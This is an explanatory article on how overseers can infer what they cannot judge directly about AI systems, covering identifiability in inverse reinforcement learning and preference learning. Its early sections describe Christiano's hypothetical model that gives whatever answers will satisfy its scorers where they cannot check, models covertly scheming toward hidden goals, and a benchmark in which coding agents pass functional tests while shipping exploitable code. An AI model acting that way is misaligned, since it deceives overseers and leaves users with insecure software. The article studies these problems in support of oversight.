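# Inferring what overseers cannot judge directly from what they can

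## What overseers can and cannot judge

An overseer is a person or panel that judges what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does, in order to train it, correct it or decide whether to release it. Overseers can reliably judge some things, such as which of two short summaries reads better, but they judge others badly or not at all, such as whether a system would behave the same way if nobody were watching. Researchers have tried to infer the things overseers cannot judge well by treating the available judgments as evidence and calculating which hidden facts could have produced them.

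Two bodies of work bear on this. In engineering risk analysis, analysts use probabilistic inversion to turn experts' judgments about observable quantities into a probability distribution over hidden ones. Identifiability results are mathematical statements about which unknowns can ever be determined from a given kind of data. They come largely from machine learning, where the data are usually an agent's behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) or someone's comparisons, rankings and choices (preference inference).

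A user who asks an AI agent for a program can run it to see whether it does its job, but can't as easily tell whether it also lets attackers in. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents on 450 programming tasks built from 150 real security flaws. The instructions never mentioned security. Hidden functional tests checked whether each program did what the user asked, and hidden security tests replayed an attack on it. Depending on the agent, 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the tasks passed the functional tests, but the best agent passed both sets of tests on only 25.1 percent.

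The model Kimi-K3 wrote one of these programs when it had to rewrite the part of a Java application that imports uploaded archives and reads each entry as YAML, a text format for structured data. It wrote 207 lines, compiled them, tested them with its own checks and fixed a bug it found. The program passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used the YAML library's default reader, which acts on tags in the uploaded file that name Java classes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe reader and passed every test, so the functional tests alone could not distinguish their programs from Kimi-K3's.

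Wu and colleagues also reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the share of tasks that passed both the functional and the security tests rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, while the share that passed the functional tests fell from 89.1 to 87.6 percent. A user who watched only the functional tests would have missed the security improvement and noticed at most a slight decline.

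### Unseen, too hard, or still to come

An overseer can be unable to judge something because they do not see it, because it is too difficult, or because it has not happened yet. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

Nobody noticed the flaw in the YAML importer. A security specialist who opened the file could have spotted it, but Wu and colleagues note that users of coding agents rarely inspect the code. Overseers who see only part of what happened may also guess wrongly about the rest, so some researchers add a belief model, which describes what the overseer thinks happened based on what they were shown.

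Showing the overseer more does not help when the task itself is too hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Adding more judges tends to cancel out random errors, but not a bias that all the judges share. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it on little evidence until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to drop it. Bowkis and colleagues expect worse from AI systems that do research, since these may produce arguments that no human can follow, and an overseer could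 not judge such an argument even with all of it on the page.

An overseer cannot directly judge harm that has not happened yet, though it might recognise the harm at once if it could see it. The usual solution is to wait for the evidence, which is roughly how physics came to abandon the aether. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely put a powerful AI system where it could do serious damage and watch what happens. Developers instead rely on proxies, which are quantities or cases that the overseer can judge and that depend on the thing of interest. These include tests of honesty, probes of a model's internal workings, and trials on weaker models. Deciding how much a good result on these proxies implies about the system in use is itself one of the fuzzy tasks.

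In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the problem in terms of what a trained model has learned. Suppose a model predicts very well what a woman called Alice will say next. Anyone can check the predictions against what Alice says. The model may predict well because it represents in detail what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check an answer to the question "What is Alice thinking?" Christiano called such information inaccessible. On his definition, information is accessible if people can check it directly with the help of other accessible information, or if it arrives by transfer, and is otherwise inaccessible. Transfer happens when the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly also answers the uncheckable one correctly. For example, a model that learned to predict the next day might also predict the next year.

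Christiano conceded that transfer is the weak part of the definition. If developers train a model to answer checkable questions correctly and to give plausible, consistent answers to the rest, two very different models would get perfect scores. One gives the answers implied by its internal representation of Alice's mind. The other gives the answers it predicts will most satisfy the people scoring it, which are the true answers wherever those people can check. The models' answers differ only where nobody can check, so even developers who happened to get the honest model would have trouble knowing it. Some questions may also have no correct answer, however much effort developers put into finding one, because Alice's thoughts may have no single correct description.

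### Objectives and safety quantities

A target is something an overseer wants to know but cannot judge directly. Some targets are objectives, either what people want from an AI system or what an AI system is pursuing. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses these. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the accuracy needed depends on the use. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver can accept a wrong account of the driver's motives if the robot drives well, but someone who wants to understand those motives needs the account to be right.

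Other targets are safety quantities, such as the probability that a system will cause a particular harm. Bowkis and colleagues describe the end product of a programme of safety research as one such number: the probability, given all the evidence, that the next AI system is not scheming, by which they mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. (That makes it a safety quantity about an objective, so the two kinds of target overlap.)

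In practice, people reach a number like that by argument, since no instrument measures it. The AI company Anthropic assesses its own models in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report gives eight numbered claims to support its view of the danger from misaligned models, which are models with aims their developers did not intend. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. Outsiders then judge the argument. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version of the document.

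A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also drew on extensive private data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Waiting would not completely settle such questions either. An accident would show that the risk was above zero, but a year without one is likely whether the yearly chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

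### Working backwards from judgments

Methods for reaching a target through judgments share a common form. It begins with an assumption called the forward map: a rule that gives, for each possible value of the target, the judgments that an overseer would then make. The overseer makes some actual judgments. The analyst works backwards and keeps every value of the target that would have produced exactly those judgments. The values that remain are the compatible set. If f is the forward map, y the judgments received and θ a possible value of the target, then the compatible set is

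C(y) = { θ : f(θ) = y }.

*Probabilistic Inversion in Uncertainty Analysis and related topics* (Kraan, 2002), a doctoral thesis from Delft, gives a very simple example. The target is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the expert can judge only the difference x₁ − x₂. The expert is certain that the difference is 0, which leaves (3, 3), (−40, −40) and every other pair in which x₁ = x₂ possible. Asking a thousand more experts would not help, because they could only confirm the 0. A target is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would determine its value. If more than one value would always remain possible, as with this pair, the target is only partially identifiable.

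The compatible set can also be empty. In another of Kraan's examples, the forward map turns a number x into the pair (x, ½), so the second quantity should always be ½. If an expert thinks that quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, no probability distribution over x can reproduce the expert's view. Either the expert or the forward map is wrong, and the calculation does not show which.

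The YAML importer has the same structure. Its target has two possible values, safe and unsafe, and the forward map maps both to passes on all 14 archives, so both stay in the compatible set. A fifteenth ordinary archive would not change the set. An archive crafted as an attack would produce different results from a safe importer and an unsafe one, leaving only one value in the set.

A large compatible set is not always a problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, supply the test that matters: the judgments suffice for a question if every target in the compatible set gives the question the same answer. They write R* for the true objective, R′ for any rival, f for the source of the data and g for the question, and the condition becomes

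f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*).

In Kraan's example, "Is x₁ larger than x₂?" passes the test because the answer is no for every remaining pair. "Is x₁ larger than 5?" fails it, although the target is equally unknown in both cases.

The test involves only the forward map and the question, so an analyst can apply it before anyone has made a judgment, and can drop a planned study that could not answer the question. Skalse and colleagues also prove that ambiguity persists through later calculations. If a summary of the judgments doesn't settle a question, nothing computed from that summary alone will settle it.

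All this assumes that the forward map is correct. If the map is wrong, the analyst may end up with a small compatible set that does not contain the truth. Skalse and Abate think some error in the map is unavoidable for human behaviour, because a complete account of how people's preferences lead to their actions would answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science.

### States, actions and rewards

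Most of the vocabulary in work on objectives comes from sequential decision problems, in which an agent acts step by step. For example, a cleaning robot might have two possible states, at its dock or on the floor, and two actions in each state, staying or moving to the other state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy is to move when at the dock and stay when on the floor, and another is to choose by tossing a coin at every step.

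A reward function gives a value to each single step. Let the reward be 1 for a step that ends on the floor and 0 for a step that ends at the dock. The return is the total value of a whole course of behaviour, with later rewards counting for less. How much less depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

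where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a robot that leaves the dock at once and stays on the floor for good earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. A robot that moves at every step collects only every other reward, about 5.3 in all. The coin-tosser can expect 5, and a robot that never leaves the dock gets 0. The policy with the highest expected return, here the one that earns 10, is the optimal policy.

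Suppose an observer knows the robot is acting optimally, sees it go to the floor and stay there, and wants to infer the reward function. A reward of 1 per step on the floor explains the behaviour, but so does a reward of 2 or any other positive number, so the reward function is only partially identifiable. This doesn't affect what the robot should do in this world, because the same behaviour is optimal under all of these rewards. But suppose the owner adds a penalty of 15, on the same scale as the rewards, each time the robot leaves the dock. At a reward of 1 per step, the trip now yields 10 − 15 = −5, and the robot should stay put. At a reward of 2, it yields 20 − 15 = 5, and the robot should go. The observer can't determine which is right from the robot's behaviour before the penalty, however long they watch.

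Identifiability results describe how large the compatible set is, which values belong to it and which questions it leaves open. Probabilistic inversion assigns probabilities to those values. The analyst starts with a background distribution over the target, which Kraan compares to a Bayesian prior, and reweights it as little as possible to reproduce the overseer's judgments. A theorem gives the conditions under which this can be done. If the forward map gives two targets the same judgments, the reweighting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative odds stay as they were in the background distribution. For example, if rewards of 1 and 2 produce the same robot behavior, an analyst who starts out thinking 1 is twice as likely as 2 will still think so after watching the robot for a year.

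## Finding out what behaviour reveals about an objective

Many other rewards besides 1 and 2 per step would explain why the cleaning robot goes to the floor and stays there. An agent can be a person, a robot or a language model, and the number of reward functions that fit its behaviour depends on how it chooses and on how many different circumstances the analyst sees it in.

### What optimal behaviour leaves open

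Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in 2000 what an analyst can learn from an agent that always acts optimally in one environment, meaning a set of states and actions with rules for getting from one state to another. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when

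(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the probabilities of moving between states under action a, P_π holds the corresponding probabilities under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. So the inequality requires that, in every state, the policy's action leads to states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to.

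For the cleaning robot, the only requirement is that the reward on the floor be at least as high as the reward at the dock. Floor and dock rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 1,000 and −5, or 0 and 0.

A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, makes every action optimal, so it is compatible with any behaviour and no further observation can rule it out. Amin and Singh point out that an indifferent agent may happen to act just like one with preferences, so no algorithm can be guaranteed to recognise an indifferent agent without getting some other agent wrong. They therefore require an algorithm to be right only about agents whose reward is not constant.

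They also set aside differences of unit, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every state's reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. (The unit still matters once someone adds a penalty of their own, such as the 15 for leaving the dock.) The remaining ambiguity, called "experimental unidentifiability", is between two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the analyst watched.

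In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described a large family of reward changes that never alter optimal behaviour, called potential shaping. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from a state s to a state s′. When the agent adds up its return, the potential it gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving that state one step later. Only −Φ(s₀) survives, where s₀ is the state in which the agent started. That amount is the same whatever the agent does, so the policies keep their order.

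Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step that ends on the floor, with γ = 0.9, and the potential is 10 on the floor and 0 at the dock. After shaping, the step from dock to floor earns 10, staying on the floor earns 0, and going back to the dock earns −10. Leaving the dock at once and staying on the floor still gives a discounted return of 10, and moving back and forth at every step still gives about 5.3. But someone who read the shaped reward as a list of what the robot values would conclude that it cares about arriving on the floor and not at all about being there.

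### Agents that choose noisily

An agent that always takes its best action shows which action is best, but not by how much. Human demonstrators are less consistent, and a common model of them makes use of this. It supposes that the agent maximises its return plus a bonus, λ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how random they are. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often:

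π(a|s) = exp( [ f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s) ] / λ ).

In this formula, f(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and T(s′|s,a) is the probability that s′ comes next. The sum runs over all possible next states. The value v(s) is the total the agent can expect to collect from s onwards, including bonuses. As λ shrinks towards zero, the agent becomes optimal.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, solve this for the reward:

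f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s).

In their first theorem, an analyst knows the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ. The analyst can substitute any numbers for v, and each choice gives exactly one reward function under which the agent would behave as observed and have v as its value function. The formula therefore gives every compatible reward function, with one free number for each state. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n numbers remain undetermined.

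The terms in v are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the possible next states. So if the analyst knows λ, a noisy agent's behaviour determines its reward up to this shaping. If λ is unknown, the behaviour doesn't determine the reward's scale either, because doubling both λ and the reward leaves the policy unchanged.

Economists reached this result earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite sets of states and actions to much more general spaces.

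The cleaning robot shows how much compatible reward functions can differ when two numbers are free. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the robot leaves the dock with probability 0.8 and, once on the floor, stays there with probability 0.8. This behaviour is compatible with both reward function A, which sets v to 0 in both states, and reward function B, which sets v to 0 at the dock and 10 on the floor.

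| Step | Probability | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Move to the floor | 0.8 | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| Stay on the floor | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Move to the dock | 0.2 | −1.61 | 8.39 |

The two rewards rank the actions in opposite ways. Under A, moving to the floor earns more reward than staying at the dock, and staying on the floor earns more than going back. Under B, leaving the dock earns the lowest reward and returning earns the highest. Yet a robot with reward B behaves exactly like one with reward A. It leaves the dock despite the loss because being on the floor is worth 10 more than being at the dock, and it rarely goes back because it would lose that 10.

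Cao and colleagues observe that many popular methods in effect assume v is the same in every state, which amounts to treating the agent as short-sighted. Such a method would infer reward A for this robot even if B were the true reward.

### What other models of the agent leave open

Skalse and colleagues catalogued what remains undetermined about an agent's objective even with unlimited data on its behaviour, under several models of how the agent chooses actions. One is the agent with the entropy bonus, which they call the maximal causal entropy agent. Another is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which also favours better actions but evaluates each one as if it would act optimally from then on.

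| What the analyst knows | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The full policy of an optimal agent that uses all its best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| The full policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy agent | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Only the courses of behaviour that either noisy agent produces | The same, plus the rewards of steps it can never reach |
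| Only the courses of behaviour that the optimal agent produces | The same as for its full policy, plus almost everything about states it never visits |

S′-redistribution arises when the reward may depend on where a step ends as well as on the state and the action. Suppose the robot's wheels slip, so that half of its attempts to leave the dock fail. One reward gives 1 when the robot reaches the floor and 0 when it slips back. Another gives −99 when it reaches the floor and 100 when it slips back. Both average 0.5 per attempt, so an agent that maximises expected return behaves the same way under both. If someone repairs the wheels, every attempt succeeds, and leaving the dock gives 1 under the first reward and −99 under the second.

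Despite this ambiguity, Skalse and colleagues find that nearly every kind of data they study is enough to find an optimal policy, provided that the environment stays the same. But they also prove that if the analyst only has behaviour under one set of transition probabilities, the learned reward could have any expected value wherever the new environment's probabilities differ. The proof depends on rewards that vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, S′-redistribution no longer causes ambiguity, but shaping still does.

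### A second discount factor or a second environment

Rewards A and B lead to different behaviour once the robot discounts the future more heavily. At γ = 0.5, a robot with reward A still leaves the dock with probability 0.8. A robot with reward B leaves with probability only 0.07, and if it is on the floor, it returns to the dock with probability 0.93. Under B, being on the floor is still worth 10 more than being at the dock, but that advantage comes one step later, so it is now discounted to 5 instead of 9. Leaving the dock gives 7.61 less immediate reward than staying, so the discounted advantage is no longer large enough to make up for leaving.

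An analyst can also work backwards from the two observations to the reward. Let D be the value of the floor minus the value of the dock at γ = 0.9, and let D′ be the same difference at γ = 0.5. Suppose the robot behaves identically at both values of γ, with every probability as in the first table. Cao and colleagues' formula must then give the same rewards at both. Comparing the two actions at the dock gives 0.9D = 0.5D′, and comparing staying on the floor with staying at the dock gives 0.1D = 0.5D′. Both equations hold only if D = D′ = 0, so the reward is A, or A with the same constant added to every entry.

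Cao and colleagues' second theorem generalises this to any two agents that share a reward function but differ in their discount factors, their transition probabilities or both. It requires the two settings to be "value-distinguishing". Write γ̃ and T̃ for the second agent's discount factor and transition probabilities, and let w and w̃ be any two functions that assign a number to each state. The settings are value-distinguishing if the equation

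w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. The analyst then recovers the reward function up to an added constant, or else finds that no reward function fits both agents. In the second case, either the agents do not share a reward or the model of how they choose is wrong.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into one that a computer can check. For each action a, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where 1 and 2 mark the two settings, and then stacks the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The matrix has 2|S| columns because there are two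 unknown value functions, and its rank is always at least one lower because behaviour cannot determine the constant.

If only the discount factor changes, the test is simpler. The analyst subtracts each action's transition matrix from that of one chosen action, stacks the differences and checks that the result has rank |S| − 1. The robot has two states, and its one difference, between staying and moving, has rank 1, so it passes. It would fail if both buttons had the same effect. Its choices would then show which button it preferred in each state, but not how it ranked the floor against the dock.

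A second environment can also distinguish the two rewards without a change in the discount factor. If the robot's attempts to move succeed only half the time and γ stays at 0.9, a robot with reward A still tries to leave the dock with probability 0.8, while a robot with reward B does so with probability 0.64. This assumes that the robot is rewarded for the action it attempts, regardless of the outcome. If it is instead rewarded for where it ends up, changing the chance of success also changes the average reward for trying, so the two environments no longer have the same f(s,a). Varying the discount factor avoids this problem because it leaves the transition probabilities unchanged.

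Sometimes an assumption about the reward can replace the second setting. If the analyst knows that the robot's reward depends only on where it is and not on what it does there, Cao and colleagues' equations give a single answer from the behaviour at γ = 0.9: each step that starts on the floor earns 1.54 more than one that starts at the dock. The behaviour also partly tests the assumption, which can hold for this robot only if the probability of leaving the dock equals that of staying on the floor. Here both are 0.8, but probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 would refute the assumption. A known deadline can also help if the reward stays the same over time, because an agent with three steps left chooses differently from one with thirty. In that case, Cao and colleagues require that the available actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of time spent in each state, and that the analyst knows what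 the agent receives at the end.

### When more experts do not help

Some rewards cannot be inferred from behaviour, however many agents the analyst watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, one that depends only on its own past, such as the weather or, in many financial models, stock market movements. If the robot earned an extra 100 for every step taken while it rained, its behaviour would not reveal this, because nothing it does affects the rain. The gap is harmless as long as that remains true, but the analyst would have learned nothing about how the robot would behave if it could control the weather.

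Finite data add another difficulty, because two environments can pass the rank test while being almost the same. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which the expert earns a reward of 1 for every step in state 1. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The two environments pass the rank test for every β above zero.

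Suppose the analyst recovers the opposite reward, −1 for every step in state 1. The expert's behaviour in the first environment is optimal for this reward, because actions there don't affect where the expert goes. In the second, it falls short of optimal by an amount on the order of β. If β is small and the number of demonstrations is limited, the analyst could easily accept the reversed reward. In a third environment, where the agent can control how long it spends in state 1, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.81, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

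Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the pass-or-fail rank test with an angle. For each environment, the reward changes that leave behaviour unaltered form a subspace of all reward functions. Any two of these subspaces share the direction that adds a constant everywhere, so the second principal angle, θ₂, measures how far apart they are in their next most similar direction. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment is at most ε̂ divided by the product of a constant and sin²(θ₂/2). Halving a small θ₂ makes this bound about four times larger.

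Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the idea in a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent off course, with one expert facing a north wind and the other an east wind. They varied the strength of the wind and gave the algorithm between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert. Stronger wind made the angle larger, and the recovered rewards then transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls. They acknowledge, though, that the constants in their guarantee tend to be large, so the guarantee is useful only when the experts are very close to optimal under the recovered reward.

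A single expert can still be enough when the environment changes only slightly. The same paper bounds the loss in environments close to the one where the expert acted, measuring closeness by the largest principal angle.

Agents that respond to one another need separate treatment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a follower who reacts to another player, and aims only to find a reward that produces approximately the same best responses as the true reward. Data from a single fixed pair of policies may not be enough even for that.

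### Choosing where to watch

An analyst who can set up the environments can choose informative ones. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can impose any transition probabilities on an agent that acts optimally. Their algorithm begins with a knockout tournament. It pairs off the states and gives the agent, in each state, a choice between staying there for good and switching to the other state of the pair. The agent's choices eliminate half of the candidates in each experiment until only the best state is left, and a second tournament finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α to narrow down the value at which the agent is indifferent, which determines the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

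All the states can go through each stage together, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 27 experiments are enough.

No one has that much control over a person or a mouse, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value x alone, or it may also value a square y that lies on one of the shortest paths. The experimenter then rearranges the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, and the agent heads for y. This shows that y has value and gives some information about how much. To choose each new maze, Amin and Singh's algorithm calculates how much of the compatible set each candidate would eliminate if the agent's behaviour were as uninformative as possible, and picks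 the one that would eliminate the most.

They tried this on grids of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. Even the best reward estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to noisy experts and limited demonstrations. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward roughly. It then uses that estimate to request demonstrations in the environments where the expert's behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of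 environments.

In a test on sets of 100 random mazes, a version of the algorithm without the initial cycle was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn was after 100. The proof relies on the initial cycle, but the experiments suggest that the cycle can be much shorter than the theory requires. The algorithm often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In these mazes the expert moved at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same.

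For environments outside the available set, the guarantee has a second term that more demonstrations do not reduce. It covers the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any of the available ones. Villin and colleagues measured the loss on 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations from a varied training set. The worst-case loss was 0.244 for an analyst who watched demonstrations in only one environment, 0.196 for one who took the environments in turn, and 0.126 for one who chose them actively from the start. These results are for small environments with known transition probabilities and assume that the analyst knows λ.

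One well-chosen environment may serve as well as several. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same reward features but different layouts. Teaching a reward in the first grid is enough for both, but teaching it only in the second leaves ambiguities that can cause failures in the first, even with unlimited feedback.

### Acting while the reward is still uncertain

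Analysts often have to act while more than one reward is still compatible with the observed behaviour. One option is to use a rule to choose among them. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses a least-squares reward, which gives the calculation a definite target and lets analysts study how estimates of it improve with more data. But being chosen by such a rule doesn't make a reward more likely to be the true one.

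Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the use to which the reward will be put. The test for whether data suffice for a question answers only yes or no, whereas they measure how much a wrong answer could cost. Let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. Their rule is to choose the x that minimises

max L(r, x) over all r in the compatible set.

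They call the value at this minimum the "uninformativeness" of the data for that use. If it is too high, the analyst needs more data or must accept a weaker guarantee.

The worked example concerns Alice, who likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees. The algorithm must estimate how much she prefers a policy of always steering right along a road to one of always steering left. The answer under her true reward, which is not given to the algorithm, is 0.39. The algorithm receives six pieces of feedback, made up of demonstrations and comparisons, and the rewards compatible with all six give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust choice is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary compatible reward could give an error of up to 1.64.

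The range also includes zero, so the feedback does not show whether Alice prefers right over left. Reporting only the 0.20 would hide this, which is a good reason to report the worst-case error as well.

The rule protects against the worst reward in the compatible set, so it needs limits on how extreme a reward can be, and those limits may decide the answer. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner deducts 15 from the reward each time the robot leaves the dock, but doesn't know what a step on the floor is worth. At a reward of r per step, the trip yields 10r − 15. The owner must either send the robot or keep it docked. If r lies between 0 and 2, sending it could lose 15 and keeping it docked could forgo at most 5, so the rule favours keeping it docked. If r could be as high as 4, keeping it docked could forgo 25, so the rule favours sending it. The robot's past behaviour is compatible with both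 ranges, so the owner has to get the upper limit from another source.

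## Finding out what comparisons reveal about an objective

An analyst can show someone two options and ask which is better, instead of watching an agent act. Developers of language models rely heavily on such comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts their choices. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This can go wrong if the choices show which answers are better but not by how much.

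### How errors show the size of a difference

The usual forward map for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. It gives each option a value u and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)])).

If A and B have equal value, the judge is as likely to choose one as the other. If A is worth 1 more, the judge chooses A 73 percent of the time, and if it is worth 2 more, 88 percent. An analyst who knows the share p of choices that went to A can therefore work backwards to the difference:

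u(A) − u(B) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

A judge who never made mistakes would choose A every time, whether it was worth 1 more or 100 more than the alternative, so the analyst would learn only the order of the options.

Even with an error-prone judge, only differences in value affect the choices, so adding 5 to every value leaves them unchanged. Large differences are also hard to measure, because the judge so rarely picks the worse option. It does so about once in 8,100 comparisons at a difference of 9, and about once in 60,000 at a difference of 11. To measure a large difference between A and B without waiting for such rare mistakes, an analyst can compare them with options of intermediate value and add up the smaller differences. This requires a chain of comparisons from A to B, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows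 that the amount of data needed depends on how well the comparisons connect the options.

Checking these sums also tests the model. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A should beat C by 2. Real judgments may not add up this way. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when they don't, standard fitting finds the values whose predicted percentages come closest to the observed ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. For example, suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 60 percent to 40. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted values are equal. If there are almost no comparisons of A with C, the fit ranks A highest and predicts that it beats C 69 percent of the time, although judges prefer C.

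### Comparing whole courses of behaviour and fragments

For sequential tasks, Bradley-Terry judges compare trajectories by their returns. Skalse and colleagues worked out which aspects of the reward function remain undetermined even after unlimited comparisons of this kind, assuming the analyst knows how error-prone the judge is.

| What the judge compares | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Fragments of any length, with Bradley-Terry errors | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
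| Whole courses from a starting state, with Bradley-Terry errors | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach |
| Fragments, without errors | At least the scale and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps single-step rewards in the same order and leaves zeros at zero |
| Whole courses, without errors | At least the scale and everything that stays undetermined with errors |
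| Gambles between whole courses, without errors | Exactly the scale and what stays undetermined for whole courses with errors |

Fragments reveal so much because a judge can compare a single step with doing nothing, which has a return of 0, so the answers give the reward for that step directly. This makes it easy to tell apart rewards A and B for the cleaning robot, even though they lead to identical behaviour. A judge with reward A prefers a robot that leaves the dock to one that stays there for a step in 80 percent of comparisons, while a judge with reward B prefers it in about one in 2,000. But if the robot always starts at the dock and the judge sees only whole courses, the two rewards give every course the same return, and no number of comparisons can tell them apart.

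Errorless comparisons are an exception to the finding that most data are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. An errorless judge who compares outcomes ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whatever the size of the prize. But the risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 and not if it is 9. The analyst can find out whether it is worth taking by asking the judge to compare the gamble itself with the safe action.

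Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for error-prone judges depend heavily on the exact form of the errors. Many other kinds of error would not reveal how much better one option is than another.

### Returns or regret

People may not compare fragments by return. Knox and colleagues describe two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher return because only the second includes a penalty, for the scrape, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

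Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which measures how far a fragment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes and later rewards count in full,

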